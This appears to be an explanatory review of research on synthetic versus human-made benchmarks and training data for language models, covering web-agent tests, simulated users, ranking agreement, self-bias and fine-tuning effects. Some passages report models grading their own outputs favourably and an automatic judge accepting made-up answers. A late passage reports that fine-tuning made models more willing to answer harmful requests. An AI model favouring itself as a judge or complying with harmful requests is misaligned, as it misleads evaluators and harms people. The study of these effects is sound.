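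Operator scored close to 90% on WebVoyager and completed 83% of the easy tasks on the new test, so the mix of tasks could account for most of its drop. The mix can't explain the results of Browser Use, an open-source agent whose reported score was also close to 90% but which completed only 30% of the new tasks. The published averages imply that the four weaker agents completed only about 55% of the easy tasks.

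Some of the remaining difference comes from the grading. The developers of Browser Use relied on WebVoyager's automatic judge, a model that looks at screenshots and the agent's final answer. In the WebVoyager paper, this judge agreed with people 85% of the time. When Xue and colleagues tested the method on newer agents, with GPT-4o as the judge, agreement was only 71–77%. The judge often accepted final answers that contained made-up information. The rules also differed, because Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google Search. The drop in published scores therefore exaggerates how much simpler the WebVoyager tasks are, and the crude agent's results are a better guide.

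Xue and colleagues suggest that the generation process may have made the WebVoyager tasks simple, but they didn't test this. The new test also covers nine times as many websites, and the researchers chose old tasks that were as distinct as possible. The check by He and colleagues may also have favoured simple tasks, because an agent can often complete a task by looking something up when the answer is on the website. Having GPT-4 Turbo write tasks for the same 136 websites would separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the sites.

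*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later reported 22 runs on Online-Mind2Web with 12 language models and two agent frameworks. The best score was 42.3%, from GPT-5 in the SeeAct framework. SeeAct's score in the earlier study was 30.7%. The later runs did not include Operator, so the lower top score does not show that agents got worse. All of these figures are for agents from 2025, and current agents would probably score higher.

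### When a model plays the customer

Some tests have only one synthetic part. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop, while another model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change database records and must follow the company's policies. The simulated customer has private instructions, such as to return an air purifier. At the end, an automatic check compares the database with the expected result. Researchers can measure how far the simulated customer distorts the score by replacing it with a person and leaving everything else unchanged.

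Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in conversations with an agent, GPT-5.2. The conversations covered 165 τ-bench tasks, with three per task. They then ran the same agent with 31 simulators in place of the people. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators and reached 77.8% with the most favourable one, which overstated performance by 14 percentage points.

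Developers had trained four of the simulators specifically to imitate users or to sound human, and the agent did worse with each of them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions, not to greater realism.

The researchers compared people and simulators on communication style, how much information they gave, how they handled uncertainty, and how they reacted when things went wrong. The table gives examples of large differences.

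| Area | Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Style | Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information | Details such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Uncertainty | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that suggest another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

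In the air purifier task, the agent asked for the customer's name, ZIP code and, if possible, order number. The person typed only a name and a ZIP code. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added that it couldn't remember the order number. The person finished the task in eight turns and GPT-4o in three.

Simulators don't all differ from people in the same direction. UserLM-8B expressed uncertainty in 3.0% of its messages, less than half the human rate. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5-mini suggested another approach less often than people did. The measure of reactions to errors is rough because it counts certain words and phrases whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

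Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode" by cooperating and offering information early. This is plausible, but they did not vary these behaviours separately to see which affected the success rate.

#### Calibration

An average success rate can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a simulator makes the agent's success rate 10 points too high on the easy half and 10 points too low on the hard half. The average is exactly right, but the results for each half are wrong. To detect this, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated the expected calibration error,

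ECE = sum over groups b of (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, and the two values of p are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. In the invented example, the ECE is 0.10. A task's difficulty was the agent's average success rate on it across all the simulators.

The ECE was 0.096 for GPT-4o and 0.172 for GPT-5.1. Even a perfect simulator wouldn't score zero, because groups of people differ from one another. The ECE between the study's three groups of participants was 0.081. GPT-4o therefore predicted the agent's success with people almost as well as another group of people did, even though its messages read very differently from theirs. A simulator can evidently be unrealistic in style and still give a fairly accurate success rate.

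Making a simulator's style more realistic can make its success rates less accurate. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans, but the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

#### Whom does the simulator represent?

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller overstatement on average, but a large one for some people. They first ran a GPT-4o agent five times on each τ-bench retail task, with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. This selection set the average success rate with the simulated customer at 50%. With participants in the United States as customers, it was 45.2%.

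Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators underestimate agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. On tasks the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, its success rate fell from 60% to 39.0% with people.

The first of these results may partly reflect how the tasks were chosen. An agent that completes a task one time in five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row. Some of the "always failed" tasks were probably like this, and the agent would probably have done better on them in a new set of runs, even with the same simulator. This doesn't easily explain the drop on the moderate tasks, but with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

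The average for the United States combines two groups with very different results. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its 50% success rate with the simulator nearly matched the result for the first group but overstated performance for the second by about 11 points. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because they recruited participants by both race and dialect, they can't separate the effects of the two.

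Among participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates were between 43.5% and 46.2%. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

#### One agent, many scores

Changing the model that simulates the customer can affect an agent's score as much as replacing the simulator with people. When Seshadri and colleagues ran the GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks, it succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

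Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, found a wider range with a newer agent. They kept the GPT-5.5 agent unchanged and ran it with seven customer simulators on 375 tasks from newer versions of τ-bench, which add telecom and banking. The agent's mean reward, averaged over the four kinds of business, was 0.644 with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer and 0.796 with Gemini-3.5-Flash. On retail tasks alone, it ranged from 0.588 to 0.886.

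Jain and Sandhu checked whether each simulator obeyed its own instructions, which include waiting for the agent to ask before giving information, but they did not compare the simulators with people. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote several criteria for each task, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed them, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the conversations. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulator broke at least one criterion.

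The most common fault was giving information too early, as when a simulated telecom customer opened with a name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. The agent's success rate was 4 points lower on average in these conversations, though it was higher for some simulators and types of business. This is evidence against the idea that early information makes tasks easier, which is one part of the "easy mode" explanation, but the conversations may also have differed in other ways.

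When the customer gave information too early, the agent made about one fewer tool call, such as a database lookup, in successful conversations. It received the same score even though it did less of the information gathering that the task was supposed to test.

Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. When a simulator departed from its assigned goal, for example by stopping too soon, the agent's success rate fell by 52 points on average. GPT-5.4-mini broke its instructions more often than any other simulator, and the agent did worst with it. A low score with such a simulator may reflect the simulated customer's mistakes more than the agent's.

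These results are limited because Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per simulator and used the same model to write and apply the criteria. When they checked telecom conversations mechanically, they found 54 in which the simulator had skipped a required action, and 23 of these had passed every criterion.

Even the success rate with real people is an imperfect measure of how well the agent served them. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. Some participants may have missed mistakes in the database, while the check may have rejected acceptable solutions. Using a model as the rater would introduce a different error, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than the participants did,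 although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

### When tasks from real records are easier

Tasks built from real records are not always harder. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models work in a team. In each of its 240 tasks, a scripted teammate creates a problem, such as by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding an important fact. The researchers built 94 of the tasks from real records, such as aviation accident reports and clinical cases, and 146 from existing benchmarks and datasets.

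They compared the two groups on the seven aspects of teamwork that had tasks of both kinds. Models scored 10.4 points lower on the benchmark-built tasks (interval 6.2 to 14.4), so a team that used only those tasks would have underestimated how well models do on the tasks from real records. The two sets of scores were still strongly correlated across models and reasoning settings, at 0.99.

Some of the benchmark-built tasks come from SWE-bench, whose issues arose in real software projects, and others come from recorded negotiations between people. Since not all benchmark-built tasks are model-written, the comparison doesn't show that model-written tasks are harder than real ones.

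The two groups also cover different kinds of situation. The easiest tasks came from accident reports. Problems that require a team to pool its members' knowledge were among the hardest, and all of them came from benchmarks and datasets. The 10-point difference may therefore be another effect of the mix of situations.

Tasks based on real records also differ from real work. Wu and colleagues turned each record into a short scenario with an outcome that a program could check, and scored a model only on tasks it could solve alone when it had all the facts. Accident reports are also written with hindsight, so whoever turns one into a task already knows which detail mattered. The crew had to pick that detail out from everything else happening at the time.

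## Can a synthetic test still rank models correctly?

A synthetic test can rank models correctly even when its scores are too high. The ranking is most reliable when the models differ widely in ability, and least reliable when they are close or when one of them generated the test.

Many people who use a test only want to know which model is better. Suppose three models score 50%, 60% and 70% on a human-curated test, and 65%, 75% and 85% on an easier synthetic one. The synthetic test overstates every score by 15 points, but it ranks the models in the same order, so anyone choosing between them would make the same choice. This is the main defence of synthetic tests, and it holds only if no model gains enough to overtake a better one.

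Equal gains become impossible on a very easy test, because no score can exceed 100%. Strong models then gain less than weak ones and the differences shrink. If two models score 70% and 80% on 200 questions, the gap is 2.3 times its standard error, so the order is probably right. If they score 96% and 98% on 200 easier questions, the gap is only 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) describes a failure of this kind. GPT-4.1-mini wrote such easy questions that every model scored near 100%, and the Pearson correlation with scores on the human-written questions was only 0.28. (Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no linear relationship.)

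### Comparing two rankings

Spearman correlation compares the order of the models instead of their scores. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

The table applies this to five solvers' accuracy on the two versions of CondaQA, the reading test about negation. The scores come from the earlier version of Gill and colleagues' paper, in a setup where the solver answered a question about all the related passages in a single chat.

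| Solver | Human-written | Rank | Generated | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 1 | 81.4 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 2 | 79.7 | 4 | 4 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 3 | 83.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 4 | 76.3 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 5 | 84.1 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 26, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 26 / (5 × 24) = −0.3.

Most of the disagreement comes from GPT-4o, which moves from last place to first. The synthetic version of DROP, the test about quantities, greatly overstates performance but still ranks the models correctly. Each of the five solvers scores 17 to 24 points higher on it than on the human-curated version, and they finish in the same order on both, for a correlation of 1.

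Gill and colleagues conclude from CondaQA that synthetic tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. Their data are too limited to establish this. With only five models, a correlation of −0.3 or lower would occur about a third of the time even if the rankings on the human-written and generated versions were unrelated. The top four solvers on the generated version are within 4.4 points of one another, a gap of fewer than three of its 59 questions.

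The other setup, with a separate chat for each passage, gives a similar correlation of −0.34, but for a different reason. In this setup, GPT-4o stays near the top on both versions, and Qwen moves from last to first. If the generated questions favoured particular models, the same models should have risen in both setups.

The perfect correlation on DROP is harder to attribute to luck, since two unrelated rankings of five models would match only 1 time in 120. It still doesn't show that the test can separate models of similar ability.

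### Evidence that the order survives

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest support for synthetic tests. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write multiple-choice questions from a short description of what each test should measure. The model checked its work at each step and used its hardest questions so far as examples when writing harder ones. The researchers then compared 12 models' scores on these tests with their scores on human-made tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and common sense. The average correlation was 0.97 by Spearman's measure and 0.95 by Pearson's. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o mini produced tests with Pearson correlations between 0.69 and 0.85.

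They also argue that faulty questions need not disturb the order. If a share K of the questions is faulty, and two models do equally well on the faulty ones, then

observed gap = (1 − K) × true gap.

The researchers checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that 6 (7.5%) were faulty. At that rate, a true gap of 10 points would shrink to 9.25. The better model would still come first, but detecting the smaller gap would take more questions.

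*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, found much weaker agreement, with Pearson correlations of 0.65 to 0.79. It used the same generation method and the same three human-made tests, but it had 50 questions per subject instead of 500, which makes scores noisier. It also averaged over seven generators, some of which may have produced worse tests than GPT-4o mini.

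The laboratory tasks of Cai and colleagues also offer some support. Average scores were much higher on the generated tasks, but the four Claude models finished in the same order as on the expert-curated ones. This would happen by chance once in 24 times. The order was also easy to predict, since the models ranged from the small Haiku 4.5 to the larger and newer Opus 4.6. Even on the expert-curated tasks, only the models at the extremes of the full ranking had statistically significant differences in score. Cai and colleagues make no similar claim about the order of the OpenAI models they tested.

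### Evidence that it does not

Results are worse for tests of agents. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five models up to 16 hours per benchmark to build cheap substitutes for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model could study how seven systems, in some cases including itself, had performed on the original test and revise its questions and grading accordingly. The researchers then collected new answers from those seven systems and from three others that the model building the test had not been able to query.

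Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of systems that the substitute puts in the same order as the original. Random ordering would give about 50%. The ten substitutes scored between 41% and 69%, and only five beat 50%. The Spearman correlations ranged from −0.19 to 0.59, and with ten systems even 0.59 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Some substitutes scored models accurately but ranked them poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's version of SWE-bench Verified was only 3 points off on average, but it put just 43% of pairs of models in the right order. Claude Opus 4.7's version overstated performance by 22 points on average, yet it had the best Spearman correlation of all. An evaluator therefore can't judge a substitute's ranking by how accurate its scores are.

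Fitting a test to known results can also mislead its developer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version of SWE-bench Verified correctly ordered 70% of pairs among the seven systems the model could study, but 14% of pairs that included at least one of the other three.

Ranking models correctly was harder with these substitutes than with the multiple-choice tests. Many of the systems were close in ability, at least on SWE-bench Verified, where a substitute could be within 3 points of their scores on average and still rank them in the wrong order. The substitutes also graded responses to prompts, whereas the originals require an agent to act over many turns. A model that writes good code in one response may still react poorly to unexpected output, which a substitute without those turns would not measure.

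Differences in what the questions ask for can also change a ranking. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five models at answering questions using retrieved documents. The synthetic and human tests ranked them very differently, with some negative values of Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. *Benchmark^2* (2026) treats values above 0.7 as high agreement between tests and values below 0.4 as low. By that standard, even the best substitute in the study by Zhu and colleagues has low agreement, since 69% of pairs in the right order corresponds to a tau of about 0.38.

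In the retrieval study, the synthetic questions were generally more specific and technical than the human ones, while real users' questions were often general or even vague. A model that is good at finding a precise fact may not be the best at working out what a vague question means.

### When a contestant writes the test

Unequal gains are especially likely when one of the models being compared also wrote the test. According to Gill and colleagues, *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) reported such self-bias.

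*SILENCER* gives a way to measure this. A raw score isn't enough, because a model may do well on its own test simply because the test is easy for everyone. The researchers therefore divide the model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-made test.

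Suppose a model scores 80% on a test it generated, where the reference models average 70%, and 63% on a human-made test, where they average 60%. Dividing its score by the reference average gives relative scores of 1.14 and 1.05. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.09.

Across seven models, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about 6 percentage points, which is enough to change the order of closely matched models. The measure depends on the human-made test being fair, and the researchers found signs that some models had seen its questions in training. Such exposure raises those models' relative scores on the human-made test and makes their self-bias look smaller than it is.

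To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues took the human-made test and replaced one ingredient at a time.

| Possible cause | What they changed | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | The model reworded the human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Favourable topics | The model wrote the questions; o3-mini reworded and answered them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | The model answered the human questions, and its answers became the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

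The effects overlap, so they add up to slightly more than the total, but the answer key clearly matters most. A model that wrote the key tends to repeat its mistakes when it takes the test, so it gets marks for wrong answers, and a better model loses marks for answering those questions correctly.

This undermines the argument that faulty questions leave the order intact, because that argument assumes that both models do equally well on them. About 12% of the answers in the generated mathematics tests were wrong, judging by o3-mini's check. Suppose the generator gets 70% of the sound questions right and a rival gets 75%. On the faulty questions, suppose the generator matches the wrong key 70% of the time and the rival 10%. (These four percentages are invented.) Their scores are

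- generator: 0.88 × 70% + 0.12 × 70% = 70.0%
- rival: 0.88 × 75% + 0.12 × 10% = 67.2%

The weaker model comes first.

The scores from Gill and colleagues show little sign of self-bias. In the single-chat setup, the three OpenAI models gained an average of 9.3 points on the CondaQA questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, compared with 3.0 for Llama and Qwen. But GPT-4 Turbo gained only 3.0, and with separate chats the averages were much closer, at 10.2 and 7.7. On DROP they were almost equal, at 20.7 and 21.0. The lack of a clear self-bias fits the explanation based on answer keys, because people supplied the answers to the generated questions in that study. But the study used so few questions that it could have missed a modest self-bias.

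### Sharing the writing among several models

*SILENCER* reduces self-bias by having several models write the test. The models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and look at one another's answers before settling the answer key. Their tests are then combined, with more weight given to those whose results agree with the combined result. Across three subjects and two generation methods, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the average Pearson correlation with human-made tests rose from 0.66 to 0.83.

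Most of the reduction in self-bias came from combining tests generated by different models. In mathematics, with the better generation method, changing individual questions lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests with equal weights lowered it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights lowered it to 0.014. Combining tests works largely by dilution, since each of three equal contributors writes only a third of the questions. With equal weights, self-bias was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven.

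Self-bias is evidently not the only reason synthetic and human-made tests disagree, because the correlation remained well below 1 even after self-bias had almost disappeared. The procedure also used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. And it corrects the answer key only if the models make different mistakes, because comparing their answers can't reveal an error they all share.

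### Writing the questions and judging the answers

Translation has no single right answer, so the model that writes the test texts often grades the translations too. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separates the bias introduced by each of these roles. Researchers from Google and ETH Zurich had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and each model graded the translations of the texts it had written.

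The table shows each translator's average rank on each model's test. Lower is better, and the averages are below 2 because translations can tie.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test, so at least two of the three tests ranked the wrong model first. Claude came last on the other two models' tests.

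Xu and colleagues define self-bias here as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the others. For Claude, this is

1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) / 2 = −0.55,

where a negative value means that the model favours itself. Gemini's figure was −0.26 and GPT-4.1's was −0.29. These figures may exaggerate a model's self-preference, because the other two models also favour themselves, which pushes their rivals down.

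To isolate the effect of writing the test more cleanly, Xu and colleagues used MetricX-QE, a separate program, to grade the translations. The self-bias was then −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. All three had a significantly larger bias when they also did the grading, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound. GPT-4.1 is a partial exception, because its bias was −0.44 when it only judged translations of human-written texts into English, more than when it did both jobs.

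Part of the writing bias arose because the models wrote a reference translation along with each text, which steered them toward texts they could translate. But bias remained when they wrote only the texts. In languages they handled poorly, the models repeated themselves in distinctive ways. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba contained heavy repetition, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. A model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did.

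More varied texts reduced the bias, though sometimes only slightly. The researchers selected the 50 texts from each model that least resembled its other texts, and compared them with 50 chosen at random. With MetricX-QE as the grader, Gemini's bias went from −0.21 to −0.17 and GPT-4.1's from −0.24 to −0.20, while Claude's small bias disappeared. The original prompt had already specified a range of topics, lengths and styles, so asking for variety in the prompt was not enough.

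In a separate experiment with open-ended chat questions, Gemini and Claude showed less self-bias when they wrote in English than in Bemba. Gemini's bias was −0.02 in English and −0.39 in Bemba, and Claude's was 0.01 and −0.18. Xu and colleagues describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero, but GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in both, almost the same as in Bemba. Having models write in a language they know well therefore doesn't reliably remove self-bias.

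The three models agreed much more closely about weaker models. In Bemba, all three of their tests ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third, and differed mainly in how far behind they placed Qwen3. The gaps between these weaker models were large, and none of them had written or graded a test.

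## What does the gap do to models trained on synthetic data?

Models trained only on synthetic data usually do worse than models trained on the same number of human-curated examples. The loss is often small, and adding a few human examples to the training data can recover much of it. Synthetic data can still be better value, because a developer can afford far more of it. It is harder to tell how much of the loss comes from synthetic data being simpler, because model-written examples also differ from human ones in length, format and accuracy.

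### Why training tolerates errors that spoil a test

Suppose that 20% of the answers in a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong, at random. A perfect model would score 80% if the set were used as a test. But a model trained on the set can still get every new question right by learning the most common answer for each kind of question, because about four in five examples of each kind have the right answer. This helps explain why GPT-3 improved so much after training on the Self-Instruct data, although only about half of the examples were fully sound.

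Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) rely on this tolerance in *Task-Aware LLM Routing*. They trained a router, a program that picks which language model should answer each query, on synthetic questions and answers that they did not check exhaustively. The router learns how well each model does on a type of task, so an error in a single item matters little. Such errors can be frequent. In *Routing with Generated Data* (2026), the answers from two generators agreed with a stronger model's answers only 65% and 75% of the time on average.

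Averaging over many examples doesn't remove an error that the generator makes consistently. If the generator always misreads double negatives, a model trained on its data learns to misread them too. Averaging doesn't fix a consistent lack of complexity either, because a thousand questions that each need one fact give a model little practice in combining two.

### Replacing human examples step by step

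Ashok and May, who found that synthetic questions reuse more of the source's wording, also tested how training on synthetic data affects a model. In the same eight datasets, they replaced a growing share of the human training examples with ones generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, keeping the size of each training set fixed. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each mixture and tested it only on items from the human datasets.

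Training on purely synthetic data gave worse results on all eight datasets, but on most of them performance fell little until the synthetic share passed 90%. A second experiment, usually with 5,000 training examples, examined synthetic shares close to 100%. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with the reference answers, for the four question datasets. The last column shows the average gain over three runs from replacing 125 of the 5,000 synthetic examples (2.5%) with human ones.

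| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic | Gain from 125 human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| FairytaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 8.6 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 2.1 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 | 9.9 |

The sharp drop on CoQA is probably due largely to format. When the synthetic share of the training data rose from 90% to 100%, exact matches with the reference answers fell from 36.2% to 13.6%. But the score stayed at 58.2% on one of the looser measures, under which an answer is correct if it contains the reference or the reference contains it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were longer than the human ones, so the trained model may have learned to give the right content with extra words. A few human examples would be enough to correct that. Format doesn't explain the drop on ROPES well, because every measure of matching text fell there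 by 8 to 11 points.

Ashok and May also trained models on two of the claim datasets and tested them on a third. Accuracy fell steadily as the synthetic share rose, by 5.6 to 7.4 points overall. They tested no mixture between 75% and 100% synthetic, so they could have missed a sharp drop near 100%, but accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points across that range. They suggest that a little human data has an outsized effect only when it comes from the same dataset as the test. If so, models mostly learn one dataset's conventions from the first hundred or so human examples, and the steady loss of 6 or 7 points is a better estimate of the general quality gap between synthetic and human data.

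To put a price on human data, they fitted a curve for each of four datasets,

score = a₀ + a₁ × log(number of synthetic examples),

and read off how many more synthetic examples would match the gain from 200 human ones. The median was 237 for FEVER, 6,006 for ROPES, 16,905 for WANLI and 36,901 for FairytaleQA. The larger figures are very rough. On a logarithmic curve, a small change in the measured score means a large change in the number of examples, and the mean for FairytaleQA was over 280,000. At the median rate for WANLI, human examples are the better purchase if each costs less than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one.

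The trends also held when GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the data, but all of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The "human" data also included model-generated text, since GPT-3 drafted WANLI's examples before people revised them and a model generated some of QAConv's questions.

### Spending the same money

Developers usually have a fixed budget, not a fixed number of examples. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. Their data were preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and responses, and a larger model chose the labels. These pairs cost about one cent each for general helpfulness and two cents for summarising, and they estimated that a human pair costs $1.30. At these prices, $1,000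 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on either synthetic or human data, and another model judged how often their responses beat reference responses. Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then stopped helping. At the highest synthetic budget, Olmo 3's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The best human dataset for helpfulness made little difference up to $1,000, but at $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarising, human data never caught up with synthetic data.

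*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found a similar pattern in text classification across many languages, this time comparing equal numbers of human and synthetic examples. The two did about equally well up to roughly 100 examples. Beyond that, results kept improving with human data but began to level off with synthetic data. A generator that repeats the same kinds of example would produce this pattern, but so would consistent errors at a fixed rate.

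Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixtures, spending 95–99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. The mixtures' average results almost never beat those of the better single source. In summarising, Llama 3.1 won 52–56% of comparisons when trained on the mixtures, compared with 59% when trained on human data alone and 72% when trained on synthetic data alone.

This result does not directly contradict Ashok and May, because the two studies tested different things. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that even the 95% mixture for helpfulness contained only about 13% human pairs, and the 99% mixture about 44%. Neither mixture tests the effect of adding a handful of human examples to a synthetic set. Still, Ashok and May's results suggest that mixtures like these should do nearly as well as human data, and some did clearly worse. The result may also depend on the small generator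 and on the use of a model as the judge.

Human-written training data was not always useful. In one human dataset, people's preferences were inferred from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models less helpful than they had been before.

Other comparisons had mixed results. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) trained classifiers for software requirements. Synthetic data raised F1 by 7.8 and 15.4 points on two tasks and lowered it by 7.9 and 9.5 points on two others. These figures use the best of several synthetic datasets for each task, so they favour synthetic data. *MolmoWeb* (2026) reports that web agents learned more from synthetic demonstrations than from human demonstrations of the same tasks. Task complexity was therefore equal, and the difference must lie in the demonstrations. For example,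 scrolling distance varied in the human demonstrations but was always one full screen in the synthetic ones, which may be easier to imitate.

### Repetitive responses and what they teach

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, studied variety instead of accuracy. They started from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 prompts with human-written responses, and had models write new responses to the same prompts. In the single-source version, one Llama 3.1 model wrote every response. In the multi-source version, four models from different developers each wrote some of the responses.

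They measured variety in wording as

lexical diversity = 100 × (1 − Self-BLEU),

where Self-BLEU is the average overlap between a response and all the others in the set. Human responses scored 89.2 and synthetic ones 79.6. For variety in meaning, they converted sentences into numerical vectors and subtracted the average similarity between pairs from 1, which gave 0.971 for human responses and 0.951 for synthetic ones. Models therefore repeated phrases more but covered nearly the same range of meanings, as one would expect when the prompts already fix the topics. The synthetic responses were also about three times as long. Length can't be the whole explanation for the repetition, because the human vocabulary grew faster even over equal amounts of text.

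The next table shows how fine-tuning changed the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Perplexity here measures how poorly the original Llama predicts the fine-tuned model's outputs, so a low value means predictable text. The last two columns come from a test in which the model chose the better of two news summaries. They show how much it favoured its own summaries over those from other sources, and model-written summaries over human ones, with 0 meaning no preference.

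| Fine-tuning data | Perplexity | Preference for its own summaries | Preference for model-written summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0.258 | 0.558 |
| One model | 1.26 | 0.193 | 0.368 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 0.159 | 0.309 |
| Human | 2.68 | −0.013 | −0.013 |

Training Llama on data from one model made its outputs slightly more predictable. Training it on data from four models made its outputs less predictable and also made it better at predicting human text than it had been before. Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that mixing sources can reduce the narrowing that synthetic data causes, though they acknowledge that a mixture differs from a single source in ways other than diversity.

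Fine-tuning on human data removed almost all of the smaller model's biases as a judge, but this may not be an improvement. Summaries from every source afterward had nearly a 50% chance of winning, as they would if the judge chose at random. The 70-billion-parameter model kept most of its preference for model-written summaries after fine-tuning on human data (0.498, down from 0.620).

Every kind of fine-tuning made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. Models fine-tuned on human data often gave low-quality harmful answers, while those fine-tuned on synthetic data gave better ones, which could make them more dangerous. However, the quality scores came from the original 70-billion-parameter Llama, which strongly preferred model-written summaries, so it may have exaggerated the difference.

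### Mapping how easily a model learns each example

The variety of a set says little about how hard each example is. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, compared synthetic and human data one example at a time with data maps, a method from 2020. A small model trains on a dataset, and after each of T stages the researchers record the probability pₜ that it gives to an example's correct label. Three figures then describe the example:

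confidence = (1/T) × Σ pₜ

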